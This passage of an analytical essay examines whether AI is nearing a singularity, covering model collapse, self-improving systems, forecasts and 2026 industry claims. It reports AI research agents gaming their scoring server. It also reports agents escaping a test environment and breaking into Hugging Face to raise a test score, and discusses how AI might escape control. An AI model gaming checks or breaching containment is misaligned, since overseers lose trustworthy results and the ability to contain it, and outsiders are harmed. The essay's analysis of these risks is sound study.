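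The argument has a gap, because showing that a process is unbounded does not show that it is impossible to compute. A program that counts upwards also creates new states without limit, and a Turing machine can run it because its tape has no fixed length. Briscoe and Dini acknowledge that the claim is difficult to prove from the theory of autopoiesis alone, and they mention a computable model of a closely related kind of system. In the claim's favour, they describe an early computer simulation that seemed to produce an autopoietic system. Later researchers found that the simulation relied on an undocumented rule in the code, so it did not show that the simulated processes could maintain themselves.

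Even if the argument were sound, it would apply to programs, and the candidate for independence is a physical industry. If robots made chips, chips controlled the robots and power stations ran both, the industry would have a real metabolism of a kind, regardless of what a simulation of it could do. It is harder to tell whether such an industry would have its own goals, as an organism does. Gomila and Müller think that a full agent may need self-sustaining processes and the needs those processes create, which in 2012 they considered very far from the technology of the time. If they are right, goal autonomy may be harder to build than self-sufficiency. The five-part definition doesn't specify which kind of autonomy it requires, and the objection is a good reason to add this.

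### Whether learning needs a human judge

Putnik, Shah and colleagues (2020), in *Machine Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems and Manufacturing Singularity*, define a manufacturing singularity, after which a program would design products and machine tools, schedule and distribute production, analyse the market and improve itself, all without people. They propose measuring how close industry is to this point by the number of human jobs that AI eliminates. But they think total autonomy is impossible, because machines can't learn difficult things without human help.

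Their argument starts from a standard theory of learning by example. A program receives examples, some in a category and some outside it, and has to find a rule that separates them. In a foundry, the category might be castings that crack under load. Since no finite set of examples guarantees a perfect rule, the rule only has to be probably approximately correct. The foundry might accept a 1 per cent error rate and want to be 95 per cent sure of achieving it.

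There can be too many possible rules for the program to search in a reasonable time. Examples are enough for some simple categories, but for harder ones the program also needs an oracle, an additional source of information that can tell it, for instance, whether a particular item belongs to the category. Putnik and colleagues conclude that people will always be at the centre of learning, because an oracle "implies human intervention".

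That last step does not follow. Putnik and colleagues say that an oracle can be a human expert, a database or a deduction system. In the foundry, a hydraulic press could do the job by loading each casting until it cracked or passed. The press needs no understanding of castings to give a correct result when the program is wrong. Putnik and colleagues describe their work as a position paper and accept that it contains no absolute proof.

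A narrower version of the argument still holds. The oracle has to know something that the learner doesn't, so the program can't consult its own rule. Doing so would lead to epistemic closure, where a system supplies its own data, targets and judgements. A press can test whether a casting cracks, but not whether customers would like its shape or whether the factory should make castings at all. People may remain the only available judges of such questions for as long as the purpose is to satisfy them. This doesn't protect against goal autonomy, which is a concern because a machine that had stopped trying to satisfy people would no longer need their judgement.

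### Independence and human control

Defenders of the five-part definition can accept both growth models, because they want to identify the point where people lose control, whether or not growth becomes infinite. Someone who looked only at the growth curves would worry more about the second model, where growth is heading for infinity, but people can end that growth on any day by withholding their work. In the first model, growth is only exponential, but once the machines can maintain themselves, a strike would hardly slow them down.

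This is a good reason to consider autonomy and independence alongside growth. But independence isn't the same as a loss of control, since a self-sufficient population of machines might do exactly as people told it. Cotra's test assumes that everyone is dead, so it can show whether the machines need human work and supplies, but not whether they would obey living people. Independence also includes not needing human permission, which requires a separate test.

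Machines could also escape control while they still needed people. Cotra thinks it plausible that AI systems could take over the world and keep control of it while depending on humans for important physical tasks. They might manipulate or coerce the people who did that work. People would keep Takahashi's ecosystem running without coercion because they could not manage without it. Even in the second growth model, everyone whose work makes up h shares the power to stop, and if one company withdrew its share of the work, its competitors could replace it.

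A definition meant to identify the loss of control should therefore make permission the main condition, meaning whether anyone can still stop or redirect the system without causing more harm than people would accept. This is less precise than an infinity and harder to test than self-sufficiency, because it depends on politics as well as engineering. If the chip factory ran a country's hospitals and electricity grid, its owners might have a working off switch but be unable to use it, because the hospitals and the grid would shut down too.

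## 2023 to 2026: whether a system that learns from its own output can improve

A population of machines that needed nothing from people would also get no corrections from them. Its world model would have to improve through other feedback, which can help only if it carries information the model doesn't already contain. Since 2023, researchers have studied the extreme case, in which a system learns only from its own output. They did so because language models were filling the internet with text that later models would train on.

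### Model collapse

The best-known experiments are in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024). In the basic procedure, the first model learns from real data and every later model learns only from data its predecessor generated. Both simple statistical models and language models got worse over the generations, an effect called model collapse. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) analyses this procedure further. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes an early stage, in which the models lose rare cases, and a late stage, in which their output shrinks to a narrow range that no longer resembles the original data.

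Rare cases disappear first because a finite sample easily misses them. If a model produces a certain kind of sentence once in a thousand tries, a sample of 100 sentences will contain none of that kind about 90 per cent of the time. A successor that learns only from this sample has no examples of them to learn from, so such sentences are unlikely ever to return.

Averages drift as well. Suppose a model estimates people's average height from n measurements, generates n artificial measurements around its estimate, and passes only those to a successor, which does the same. Each generation adds a fresh sampling error. If σ² is the variance of a single measurement (its average squared distance from the mean), the variance of the estimate after t generations is

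tσ²/n.

The second model's estimate therefore has twice the variance of the first model's, and after 100 generations the typical error is ten times as large as at the start.

### Keeping the old data

Model collapse depends on discarding the old data. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) instead trained each model on the original data plus everything that earlier models had generated, and the models did not collapse.

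The height example shows why. When the pool holds t batches, the newest batch makes up only 1/t of it, so its sampling error shifts the estimate by only 1/t as much and adds only 1/t² as much variance. The total variance is then at most

(σ²/n)(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ...) = (σ²/n) × π²/6.

Since π²/6 is about 1.64, the typical error never grows by more than 28 per cent, however many generations follow. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) studies the same procedure. By the hundredth generation, real data make up only 1 per cent of the pool. The hundredth model is slightly worse than the first, so accumulating data limits the decay but does not produce improvement.

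*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) is more pessimistic, concluding that mixing real and synthetic data generally doesn't prevent collapse unless the synthetic share shrinks to zero. According to *Context Collapse*, a synthetic share of 0.1 per cent can be enough to stop a model from improving with more data. The results on accumulation and mixing partly apply different standards. Accumulation keeps the error within a fixed multiple of its starting value, whereas *Strong Model Collapse* compares a model trained on the mixture with one trained on real data alone. A model can fall short of the second standard without collapsing in the everyday sense, because its error may only stop shrinking. Similarly, if one measurement in a thousand comes from an instrument that reads ten centimetres too high, the average will be 0.1 millimetres too high however many measurements people take.

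*When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) studied maximum likelihood estimation, the standard way of fitting a model to data. It found that accumulation can prevent collapse if the models are sufficiently well behaved, but that some models collapse severely even with accumulation.

### Autonomy and epistemic closure

Zenil (2026), in *On the Limits of Self-Improving in Large Language Models*, asks what a loop would need to improve, as Good's argument requires. He distinguishes autonomy from epistemic closure, where a system's data, targets and judgements all come from the system itself. A laboratory run entirely by robots could be autonomous without being closed, because its measurements could contradict its theories. If engineers trained each model on the previous model's essays and let the previous model do the grading, the loop would be closed even though people carried out every step.

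Zenil's analysis covers three kinds of loop:

- exact self-imitation, in which a model learns from an unlimited amount of its own output
- finite self-replacement, in which each model learns from a limited sample of its predecessor's output
- corrected learning, in which something outside the model also affects what it learns.

Exact self-imitation changes nothing. A language model's training adjusts its probabilities, q, to make the training data as unsurprising as possible on average. If the data come from a distribution p, the average surprise is

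−Σ p(x) log q(x) = H(p) + D(p‖q).

H(p) is the entropy of the data, which the new model can't affect. D(p‖q) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far q is from p. It is never negative and is zero only when the two are identical. In exact self-imitation, p is the current model, so the best possible successor is a copy of it. Suppose a model predicts rain on 70 per cent of days in a town where it rains on 60 per cent. If it generates a million years of weather and trains a successor on them, the successor also learns 70 per cent, and more computation would only make it match that wrong figure more precisely.

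Finite self-replacement tends to lose diversity. Zenil measures diversity as the probability that two random outputs differ, which is 1 − Σ pᵢ² if output i has probability pᵢ. If each generation learns from N samples and exactly reproduces their frequencies, expected diversity falls by a factor of

1 − 1/N

per generation. To see why, pick two outputs at random from the sample, allowing the same one to come up twice. With probability 1/N it does, and the picks can't differ. Otherwise the picks are two independent outputs of the old model, which differ as often as before. With 100 samples per generation, about 37 per cent of the diversity is left after 100 generations, since 0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times is about 0.37. With 10,000 samples, 99 per cent is left. If the sample starts at 100 and doubles every generation, about 98 per cent survives for ever. The loss is therefore real, but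 a system with enough computing power can make it very small.

### How much outside data is enough

For corrected learning, Zenil uses a mixture equation. Let P be the true distribution, Qₜ the model after t generations, and αₜ the share of outside data in the next round of training. If the model can represent the mixture exactly, then

Qₜ₊₁ = αₜP + (1 − αₜ)Qₜ.

Subtracting P from both sides gives the error:

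Qₜ₊₁ − P = (1 − αₜ)(Qₜ − P).

Each generation multiplies the error by 1 − αₜ. If the outside share stays at 10 per cent, about a tenth of the initial error remains after 22 generations. Cases where the outside share falls towards zero are more interesting.

If αₜ = 1/(t + 2), the shares are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and the fraction of the initial error left after n generations is

1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × ... × n/(n + 1) = 1/(n + 1),

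which goes to zero. If αₜ = 1/(t + 2)², the shares are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, and the fraction left is

3/4 × 8/9 × 15/16 × ... = (n + 2)/(2(n + 1)),

which never falls below one half.

| Generations | Latest outside share, 1/(t + 2) | Initial error left | Latest outside share, 1/(t + 2)² | Initial error left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 25% | 75% |
| 9 | 10% | 10% | 1% | 55% |
| 99 | 1% | 1% | 0.01% | 50.5% |

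The share of outside data approaches zero in both cases, but only the first removes the initial error, because its shares, 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + ..., add up to infinity. The shares in the second case, 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + ..., add up to only about 0.64. Unless some generation trains entirely on outside data, the initial error disappears if and only if the shares have an infinite sum.

This result overturns a claim in an earlier version of Zenil's paper, which he has since revised heavily. That version claimed that collapse is inevitable whenever the outside share goes to zero, and that a singularity would require systems autonomous enough to meet this condition. In the current version, Zenil accepts that the share at any one time does not settle the outcome, which also depends on the total amount of correction, the sample size and whether old data are kept. He also rejects equating autonomy with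 collapse. The new argument is sounder but poses less of a challenge to the singularity hypothesis, because a machine can escape closure without help from people.

The earlier claim still partly holds, because the mixture equation leaves out sampling errors. Suppose every generation adds a fresh error of the same typical size to an average, as in the height example without accumulation. With the 1/(t + 2) shares, the initial error still fades, but the new errors build up. After 99 generations, their combined variance is about 34 times that of one generation's error, compared with 99 times without outside data. A constant outside share of 10 per cent would keep it below 5.3 times. A system that uses less and less outside data therefore has to draw larger samples or keep its old ones to limit this build-up.

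### Learning by computation and learning from evidence

Processing data can't create information about the world that the data didn't contain. This is the data-processing inequality, a standard result in information theory. But computation can make better use of evidence a system already has. Someone who sees the numbers 2, 4, 6, 8 and works out the rule "add two" can predict 10 and 12 without new observations. Infinitely many rules fit those four numbers, so the prediction may be wrong, and only a further observation can test it.

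Zenil tested both halves of this idea on binary sequences produced by 48 hidden rules. In the first experiment, each method saw 16 bits and had to predict the next 64. A small neural network trained on the observed bits got 54 per cent right, hardly better than guessing. Another method, which searched a list of candidate rules and averaged the predictions of all those that fitted, got 75 per cent right. It had a great advantage, because Zenil had put the true rules among the candidates, whereas scientists have no list that is sure to contain the right theory.

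The second experiment compared closed and open loops. Each loop started with eight true bits and added one bit in each of 14 rounds:

| Source of each new bit | Accuracy on later bits | Hidden rules found |
|---|---|---|
| The system's own current rule | 54% | 2% |
| The true sequence, at a random position | 99% | 88% |
| The true sequence, where the system was most uncertain | 100% | 100% |

All three loops were perfectly consistent with the evidence they had accepted, so internal consistency couldn't show which were learning. True bits were, as expected, more useful than invented ones. Of the two open loops, the one that chose its own questions took about five rounds on average to find a rule, while the one that asked random questions took about seven. A more capable system can therefore get more out of each observation, a kind of positive feedback that closed self-training lacks.

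Zenil recommends searching for short programs that could have generated the data, using methods he helped develop. His own results give this mixed support. In the first experiment, averaging all the fitting rules equally gave 75 per cent accuracy, while giving more weight to shorter programs gave 65 per cent. Another measure of complexity did best at finding the exact rule, in 38 per cent of cases, compared with 17 per cent for equal weighting.

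The paper's subtitle claims that the singularity is not near without "symbolic model synthesis", but Zenil defines this term broadly enough to include a neural network that builds executable models and tests them against independent evidence. Some systems already do this for narrow problems, so the disagreement is about how general they have become. Zenil does not derive a date or a probability for a singularity.

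### Games and programs

Self-play in games shows that a system can improve using only data it generates. When a program such as AlphaZero plays against itself, every game is synthetic, but the rules provide an external check by determining who won. If the program rates a bad move highly, it still loses, and the loss exposes the error in its evaluation. The check covers only the game, so self-play at chess provides no information about silicon.

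AlphaEvolve, a system that Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, does something similar with computer programs. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), which applies it to encryption software, describes the steps:

1. A person supplies instructions, a starting program and an evaluator, which is code that scores other programs.
2. Language models propose changes to programs from a growing database.
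3. The system compiles the new programs, and the evaluator runs and scores them.
4. Only the best correct programs go into the database, and the cycle starts again.

The evaluator is the external check. If the goal is speed, for example, it can measure the program's running time, which doesn't depend on the language model's estimate. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) used the same approach to search for new mathematical constructions, again with an evaluator that the user typically provides.

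Writing a good evaluator can take most of the effort. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months refining their goals, because they discovered some constraints on a valid solution only after seeing early results. AlphaEvolve searched without step-by-step direction, but people had to work out what it should search for.

The Darwin Gödel Machine comes closer to recursive self-improvement because it modifies its own code. It is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical design by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber that would rewrite its code only after proving that the change was beneficial. Nobody had found a practical way to build one. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) instead describes coding agents that edit their own code and archive the results, so that later versions can branch off from any of them. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent*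 (2026) explains that empirical tests replace the proof. The external check is therefore the modified agent's performance when it runs.

The Darwin Gödel Machine can't change the rules for maintaining its archive and selecting parents. This limits how far it can improve itself, but also prevents agents from rewriting the procedure that determines which of them have descendants. The earlier Gödel Agent and the later Hyperagents can also edit the procedure that modifies them. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, a successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine, guides its search by whole lines of descent, according to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026). This matters for recursive self-improvement because the agent that writes the best code today may not have the best successors.

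### Anthropic's automated researchers

In 2026 Anthropic tested whether AI agents could do open-ended research if their results were easy to score. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked the agents to find ways to train a strong model when its only teacher is a weaker one. This AI safety problem resembles the one people would face if they had to supervise machines more intelligent than themselves.

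The score was the share of a performance gap that a training method closed:

(student's score − teacher's score) / (student's best score − teacher's score),

where the student's best score is what it achieves after training on correct answers. If the teacher scored 60 and the student's best was 80, a student that reached 70 would have closed half of the gap.

Two human researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and closed 23 per cent of the gap. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, or 800 hours in total, at a cost of about 18,000 dollars. They proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared their findings, and their best method closed 97 per cent. The effort wasn't equal, since two people working eight-hour days would have spent only 112 hours, but the result does show that agents can make rapid progress on this kind of problem.

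The external check was a server outside the agents' workspaces that scored their predictions. Wen and colleagues removed the correct answers from the workspaces. People also chose the problem, the models, the data and the measure of success, and gave each agent a different rough direction to start from. Without these directions, the agents soon concentrated on a few similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still did almost three times as well as the human researchers. This partly supports the worry that a company staffed by copies of one talented researcher would fall into groupthink.

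The agents also tried to get around the check. Some submitted pairs of predictions that differed on a single example and compared the scores to work out the correct answer. One trained a method from many random starting points, kept the luckiest result and built the next generation on it. On the mathematics data, an agent found that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so it ignored the teacher. The researchers had not foreseen these tricks. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) states that the company detected and disqualified such entries.

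The agents could request as many scores as they liked, so they might still have tailored their methods to the test data. Wen and colleagues therefore tried the best method on new kinds of task. It closed 94 per cent of the gap in mathematics and 47 per cent in coding, so a large part of the improvement was genuine. A second method closed 75 per cent in mathematics but made coding performance worse. When they adapted one of the leading methods to Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model, the gain was too small to distinguish from chance. The experiment automated a piece of research but did not complete a cycle of self-improvement, because nothing the agents discovered measurably improved their own successors.

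### Improving the evaluator

A fixed test eventually stops being useful. Once every candidate gets full marks, it can't show which is best, and a system may gain more from exploiting the test's flaws than from improving. Self-play largely avoids this problem because the opponent improves with the player, while the rules for winning stay the same. Most fields have no such arrangement, so someone or something has to keep devising harder tests.

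The evaluator also has to become more accurate as improvements become rarer. Suppose 1 per cent of proposed changes are real improvements, and an evaluator accepts all of these along with 5 per cent of the others. About 17 per cent of the changes it accepts are then real. If the easy improvements run out and only 0.1 per cent of proposals are real, that share falls to about 2 per cent. To get back to 17 per cent, the evaluator would have to cut its rate of false acceptances tenfold. Proposing changes ten times as fast would not raise this share, because it would also produce ten times as many false improvements.

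A second AI model may not be independent enough to judge the first. Zenil compared 26 language models on simple digit sequences and measured how each model's predictions departed from those of any mixture of the rules in the test. The average correlation between these departures was 0.47 for models in the same family and 0.29 for models in different families. Zenil calls this finding exploratory because he chose the test after seeing an earlier result. If it holds up, a judge from the same family as the system it is judging would tend to overlook the errors they share.

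Anthropic expects evaluation to replace the generation of ideas as the main bottleneck in this kind of research. It hopes better ways of learning from a weak teacher could help train agents to judge less clear-cut work, but those agents would need testing too. Zenil accepts that a system may revise its own tests, provided that something it hasn't rewritten at the same time can still show that the revision is wrong. He thinks keeping such checks independent may be harder than generating improvements.

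The chip factory could use the running time of its chips as a check, because a slow chip stays slow whatever the factory predicted. If it designed a new instrument to measure running times, it could compare the instrument with an old one before relying on it. Checking would be harder if the factory also redefined what counted as a good chip, because the new chips could pass every one of the factory's tests while being worse at the work it originally built chips to do.

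## 2023 to 2026: predicted dates fall due and company leaders say the singularity has begun

By 2023, the dates predicted in two of the best-known forecasts had arrived. Over the next three years, the heads of several AI companies announced that the singularity had started or was about to. The forecasts are easier to judge than the announcements because each forecast included a year, and one also included a price.

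### Vinge's thirty years

In 1993 Vinge expected superhuman intelligence within thirty years. Telling the Future's *Is This the Singularity?* points out that this deadline passed only a few years ago. No machine of 2023 fitted his description. GPT-4, released that year, completed only half of the tasks that take a skilled person three and a half minutes. His central forecast therefore failed, but he also gave an outer range of 2005 to 2030, which is still open. If a superhuman machine appeared in 2029, his thirty-year forecast would have been wrong by six years, which is accurate by the standards of this field.

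Whether Vinge's forecast came true also depends on which of his four routes counts. One route included people whom computers had made superhumanly capable, and Popular Science suggests that an ordinary smartphone user has powers that would awe a visitor from 1993. By that standard, his forecast came true early, but so gradually that hardly anyone noticed. However, Vinge had in mind a change as large as the one from chimpanzee to human, and smartphones have not changed people that much.

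Another date passed more recently: the 1960 curve of von Foerster and his colleagues had world population reaching infinity on 13 November 2026.

### Kurzweil's thousand-dollar brain

Kurzweil's forecast was a matter of price. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* gives a formula, fitted to the machines of the twentieth century, for the number of calculations per second, S, that 1,000 dollars buys:

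log₁₀ S = 6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11.

Kurzweil's curve gives about one calculation a day for 1900 and about 2.5 billion a second for 2000. Around 2023 it reaches 10¹⁶ a second, his estimate of the computation needed to reproduce the functions of a human brain. He also gave a higher estimate of 10¹⁹ a second for simulating every connection between neurons (10¹¹ neurons, 10³ connections each, 10² signals a second and 10³ calculations per signal). The curve reaches that level in about 2031, so if the first estimate were a thousand times too low, the date would be less than nine years later.

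Real hardware was slower than Kurzweil predicted. Nvidia's GeForce RTX 4090, the fastest consumer graphics card of 2023, went on sale at 1,599 dollars and could perform at most about 83 trillion operations a second on 32-bit numbers. That is 5.2 × 10¹³ for 1,000 dollars, or about 190 times too few. With 8-bit numbers, which can take only 256 different values, the card is eight times as fast but still falls short by a factor of 24. Kurzweil's curve reaches these two levels in about 2016 and 2019, so the hardware was four to seven years late. The comparison is generous to him because it leaves out the rest of the computer and assumes that the card always runs at its peak. The appendix doesn't specify how precise a calculation has to be, and the gap would be smaller at even lower precision.

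Meeting the target would not have brought about a singularity, because a fast enough computer still needs software that does what a brain does. Kurzweil predicted human-level AI around 2029 and the merging of humans and computers around 2045, and neither date has arrived.

### What Altman and Hassabis said

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made his case at greatest length in the June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, which begins, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." The rest of the essay is milder. Scientists had told him that AI made them two or three times as productive, and he expected existing AI tools to help people build better ones. He called this "a larval version of recursive self-improvement" but said it was not the same as an AI system updating its own code completely autonomously.

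Altman also described feedback outside software, such as income from AI paying for more data centres. If people built the first million humanoid robots, and these could mine, drive trucks and run factories, they could build more robots and chip plants. That would come close to Cotra's self-sufficient population of machines, but Altman wrote about it as a possibility.

Altman's opening metaphor of an event horizon doesn't suit his argument. Nobody outside a black hole can see past its event horizon, yet Altman predicts that people in the 2030s will still love their families, play games and swim in lakes. He also writes that exponential progress always looks vertical ahead and flat behind, although it is "one smooth curve". In Yudkowsky's terms, he uses the event-horizon school's vocabulary to make a claim about accelerating change. The neuroscientist Anil Seth made the same observation about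 exponentials in Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity* and concluded that it's a bad idea to treat the feeling of being at a critical point as evidence. Seth has the stronger argument, because people would have that feeling at any point on the curve.

Altman expected 2026 to bring systems that could work out novel insights. Shivam's *AI singularity explained* reports that in July 2026 Anthropic's Fable 5 model helped produce a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a decades-old problem in mathematics. This supports Altman's judgement, but a correct forecast a year ahead fits poorly with the idea that we have passed an event horizon beyond which the future is unpredictable.

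Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, closed a Google product event in May 2026 by saying that humanity was "at the foothills of the singularity". He explained afterwards that to him the word "means the era that we're in" (Albergotti, 2026, *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about 'singularity'*). As evidence, he said that AI agents were starting to work, coding was starting to work properly, and parts of science and mathematics were speeding up. He repeated the line at Stanford, in a conversation published by McDowell (2026), but this time he predicted that in ten years people would realise they had been standing in the foothills.

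The two versions don't quite agree, because the foothills version places the singularity ahead of us and the other says we are already in it. If the singularity is the present era, the claim is true by definition and no evidence could count against it. The foothills version is more informative. Hassabis told Albergotti that a machine with general intelligence would have to understand the physical world, and would almost certainly need to plan in images as well as words. In terms of the five-part definition, he thought the world model was still incomplete.

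### What Musk said, and Altman a year later

Elon Musk had been saying since January that the singularity had come, according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here*. On 22 July he posted "We are in the Singularity" in reply to a list of recent AI advances, and he later added that AI was already superhuman at many things. In November he wrote, "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived. Welcome to the Singularity", according to El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026). He didn't name a model or give any evidence.

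The November post was a response to a claim by the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* described the proof as still unverified. Even if the proof holds, it will be evidence of extraordinary ability only in a field where people can check the answers, which is where Cunningham and colleagues expected progress to speed up first. The AI researcher Yann LeCun replied to Musk that no car could yet drive itself in all conditions, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours.

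Altman made his second statement in a podcast interview released on 25 July 2026, saying, "We are now, like, in the singularity," and adding, "This is the moment" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*). In his 2025 essay he had carefully separated what existed from autonomous self-improvement, but the podcast remark has no such qualification. He may have meant only what he wrote in the essay, which already describes a singularity that happens bit by bit.

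Other industry leaders chose different words. Axios notes that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, prefers "the AI exponential". His co-founder Jack Clark placed the decisive step in the future. In *Import AI 458*, Clark (2026) wrote that people might soon build a system smart enough to develop its own successor, and that the tool might become independent. Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia said in March that human-level AI had effectively arrived, but he later dismissed talk of the singularity as "made up", according to The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*. In the same article, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus complained that none of the executives who say the singularity has begun had defined it. Hassabis had given a definition, but it was so broad that Marcus's complaint is nearly correct.

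### Is the speed enough?

Most of the experts who replied accepted that AI was improving fast. "Rapid progress is not itself the singularity," the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy told Business Insider, in one of several replies that Shivam collects.

Model release dates are a good example of why he is right. Anthropic took 444 days to get from Claude 3 Opus to Claude Opus 4, 186 days to reach its next leading model and 73 days to reach the one after. Each gap was about two-fifths of the one before. If that had continued, the next gaps would have been 29, 12 and 5 days, and infinitely many new models would have appeared within seven weeks. Instead, the average gap in 2026 has been about 60 days. Companies also decide what deserves a new version number, so the dates partly reflect marketing decisions.

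Yampolskiy is more sympathetic to the idea that prediction is failing. He told Popular Science that AI researchers publish so much, so quickly, that even an expert no longer knows the state of the art. This is a small version of the effect Vinge described, in which observers can't understand minds greater than their own. But researchers fall behind because there are too many papers to read, and they could understand any one of them with enough time.

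### Is there a self-improving loop?

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, doubted that even Altman believed the threshold had been crossed. He pointed out that a month before the podcast, Altman had expected AI to be doing a "significant fraction" of OpenAI's research only by March 2028. This is an effective reply if "singularity" means Good's intelligence explosion, because humans still do most of the research when machines do less than a significant fraction of it. It is less effective against the 2025 essay, where Altman said as much himself.

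Bostrom saw "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement but thought current systems lacked continual learning, the ability to keep learning while in use. He said working with one is like working with a brilliant recruit who is always on their first day. He also compared the singularity to falling into a black hole, where everything looks the same to the traveller on either side of the event horizon. That comparison may fit the loss of control, but it fits a self-improving loop less well, because people inside an AI company can measure how much of the work machines do and whether the results are getting better.

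Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter set out the objection about learning in more detail in the University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026). Training fixes a language model's weights, the billions of internal numbers that determine its behaviour, before anyone uses the model. To make it smarter, people have to start another training run with new data and tens of thousands of chips. Models help by generating training data and writing code, but only within a process that people started.

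This combines two objections. Good's argument concerns a series of machines in which each designs the next, so it wouldn't matter if every machine stopped learning once it was finished. The objection that people start and direct each round is much stronger, and Axios supports it by reporting that people still choose the research goals, check the results and run the computing infrastructure.

Machines are already very good at some steps. Shivam describes an internal Anthropic test in which Claude Mythos Preview sped up training code about 52-fold on average, compared with about fourfold for a skilled human. But Anthropic reported that its models remained much weaker at choosing goals, and said that recursive self-improvement "is not inevitable".

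Jon Crowcroft, a computer scientist at Cambridge, accepted that AI was slowly starting to do more of the work of improving AI. He didn't find this remarkable, because people have used tools to make better tools since the Stone Age and programmers have long used software to improve software. Sullivan made a similar point to Yudkowsky in 1998. This argument is a good answer to anyone who thinks feedback alone proves a singularity, but it leaves open whether the feedback has become stronger.

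### The moving list of weaknesses

Riemer and Peter also reject the question of whether machines have overtaken people. They argue there is "no single ladder" of intelligence, because AI far exceeds humans at some tasks and fails at others that any child can do. Seth likewise thinks a singularity would require AI that is good at everything and changes everything. Chalmers's version of the argument avoids this problem because it is based on a self-amplifying ability such as programming, so a machine that couldn't drive or tidy a room might still design its successor.

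Lists of things that AI can't do also go out of date quickly. Live Science cited a test of how well AI systems teach themselves new skills. As of 24 July 2026, the best AI score was 30.2 per cent, while people generally scored close to 100. In September the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported 62.7 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on its standard setup. That result is a reason not to rest the case against a singularity on a particular score, though it doesn't make Seth wrong about what a singularity requires.

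### Goals and self-sufficiency

Brian Jackson, a research director at the advisory firm Info-Tech Research Group, proposed a stricter test to Quiroz-Gutierrez. A singularity would involve an AI escaping human control and "setting its own goals and intents and the ability to self-sustain". The last two conditions correspond to goal autonomy and material independence, so Jackson's test comes closer to the second half of the five-part definition than anything the company leaders said. But it leaves out improvement, so a machine could meet both conditions without ever getting better.

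Several people think current systems fail the condition about goals. The economist Ajay Agrawal said that AI systems "do not want anything" and that any purpose they display comes from the people who set their objectives. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, believes AI systems have no innate preferences or underlying motivations and should stay that way, according to Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026). Riemer and Peter add that an AI agent's goal sits outside the model, in text that the surrounding software feeds back in at every step, and that nothing happens without that software.

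The technical reason is weaker than it looks, because the agent includes the software around the model. A thermostat's setting is on the dial, outside the metal strip, and it still guides the whole device. Who can write the goal matters more than where it is stored. If an agent could rewrite its goal for reasons of its own, it would have a degree of goal autonomy even though the model inside it never changed.

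### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity test, agents running on two OpenAI models got out of a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. They were trying to get a better score on the test. OpenAI was able to shut them down.

James Barrat, an author who has long warned about the dangers of AI, agreed with Altman that the singularity had arrived and cited the breach as evidence that AI had already "slipped from our control". Riemer and Peter instead attributed the breach to a gross failure of security at OpenAI. They thought that people who described an agent as "going rogue" were blaming the technology instead of the engineers. Crowcroft agreed that the test environment had not been closed properly, which he said other organisations do routinely.

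These readings are more compatible than they sound. Weak containment explains how the agents could leave, but not why they tried. Barrat is right that for a time the agents did things their operators had neither intended nor authorised. But Barrat's conclusion requires a lasting loss of control, and OpenAI regained control when it switched the agents off.

The breach is strong evidence of operational autonomy because the agents carried on for several days without step-by-step direction and adapted when something didn't work. It is much weaker evidence of goal autonomy. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, called it reward hacking (finding an unintended way to score well) because the agents never departed from the objective of maximising their score.

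The agents chose to break into a company as a means to the score. A defender of the other reading could argue that they set this goal themselves, since nobody gave it to them. But a navigation program also chooses an intermediate goal when it picks a road nobody mentioned, and few people would say that it has ends of its own. The breach was less innocent than this comparison suggests, because a program that will choose any means can do great harm while pursuing a goal that people gave it.

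The agents depended on people for computers and electricity. Shivam reports that they gained a foothold outside OpenAI's systems, which might have made them harder to stop. They would still have needed machines that somebody else owned and maintained, just as the computer worms Kraikivski mentions do.

The breach also corrects part of Vinge's argument about confinement. The prisoner in his thought experiment thinks a million times faster than its captors and wants to be free, but OpenAI's agents needed only a task on which they could score better by leaving.

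### Who would switch it off

Marcus argued that people can "perfectly well shut this stuff off if we want to" and mostly don't because of greed. In the same month as the breach, more than 1,100 researchers at AI companies signed a statement asking governments to prepare ways to slow AI development in case automated research outpaced the institutions that monitor it. One of them, Leo Gao of OpenAI, wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

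Marcus and Gao agree that the off switch works. Gao argues that a company that used it would fall behind its competitors, so each company has a reason to wait for the others. This is a kind of loss of control, but it comes from competition between people, and governments could still end it by making the companies stop together.

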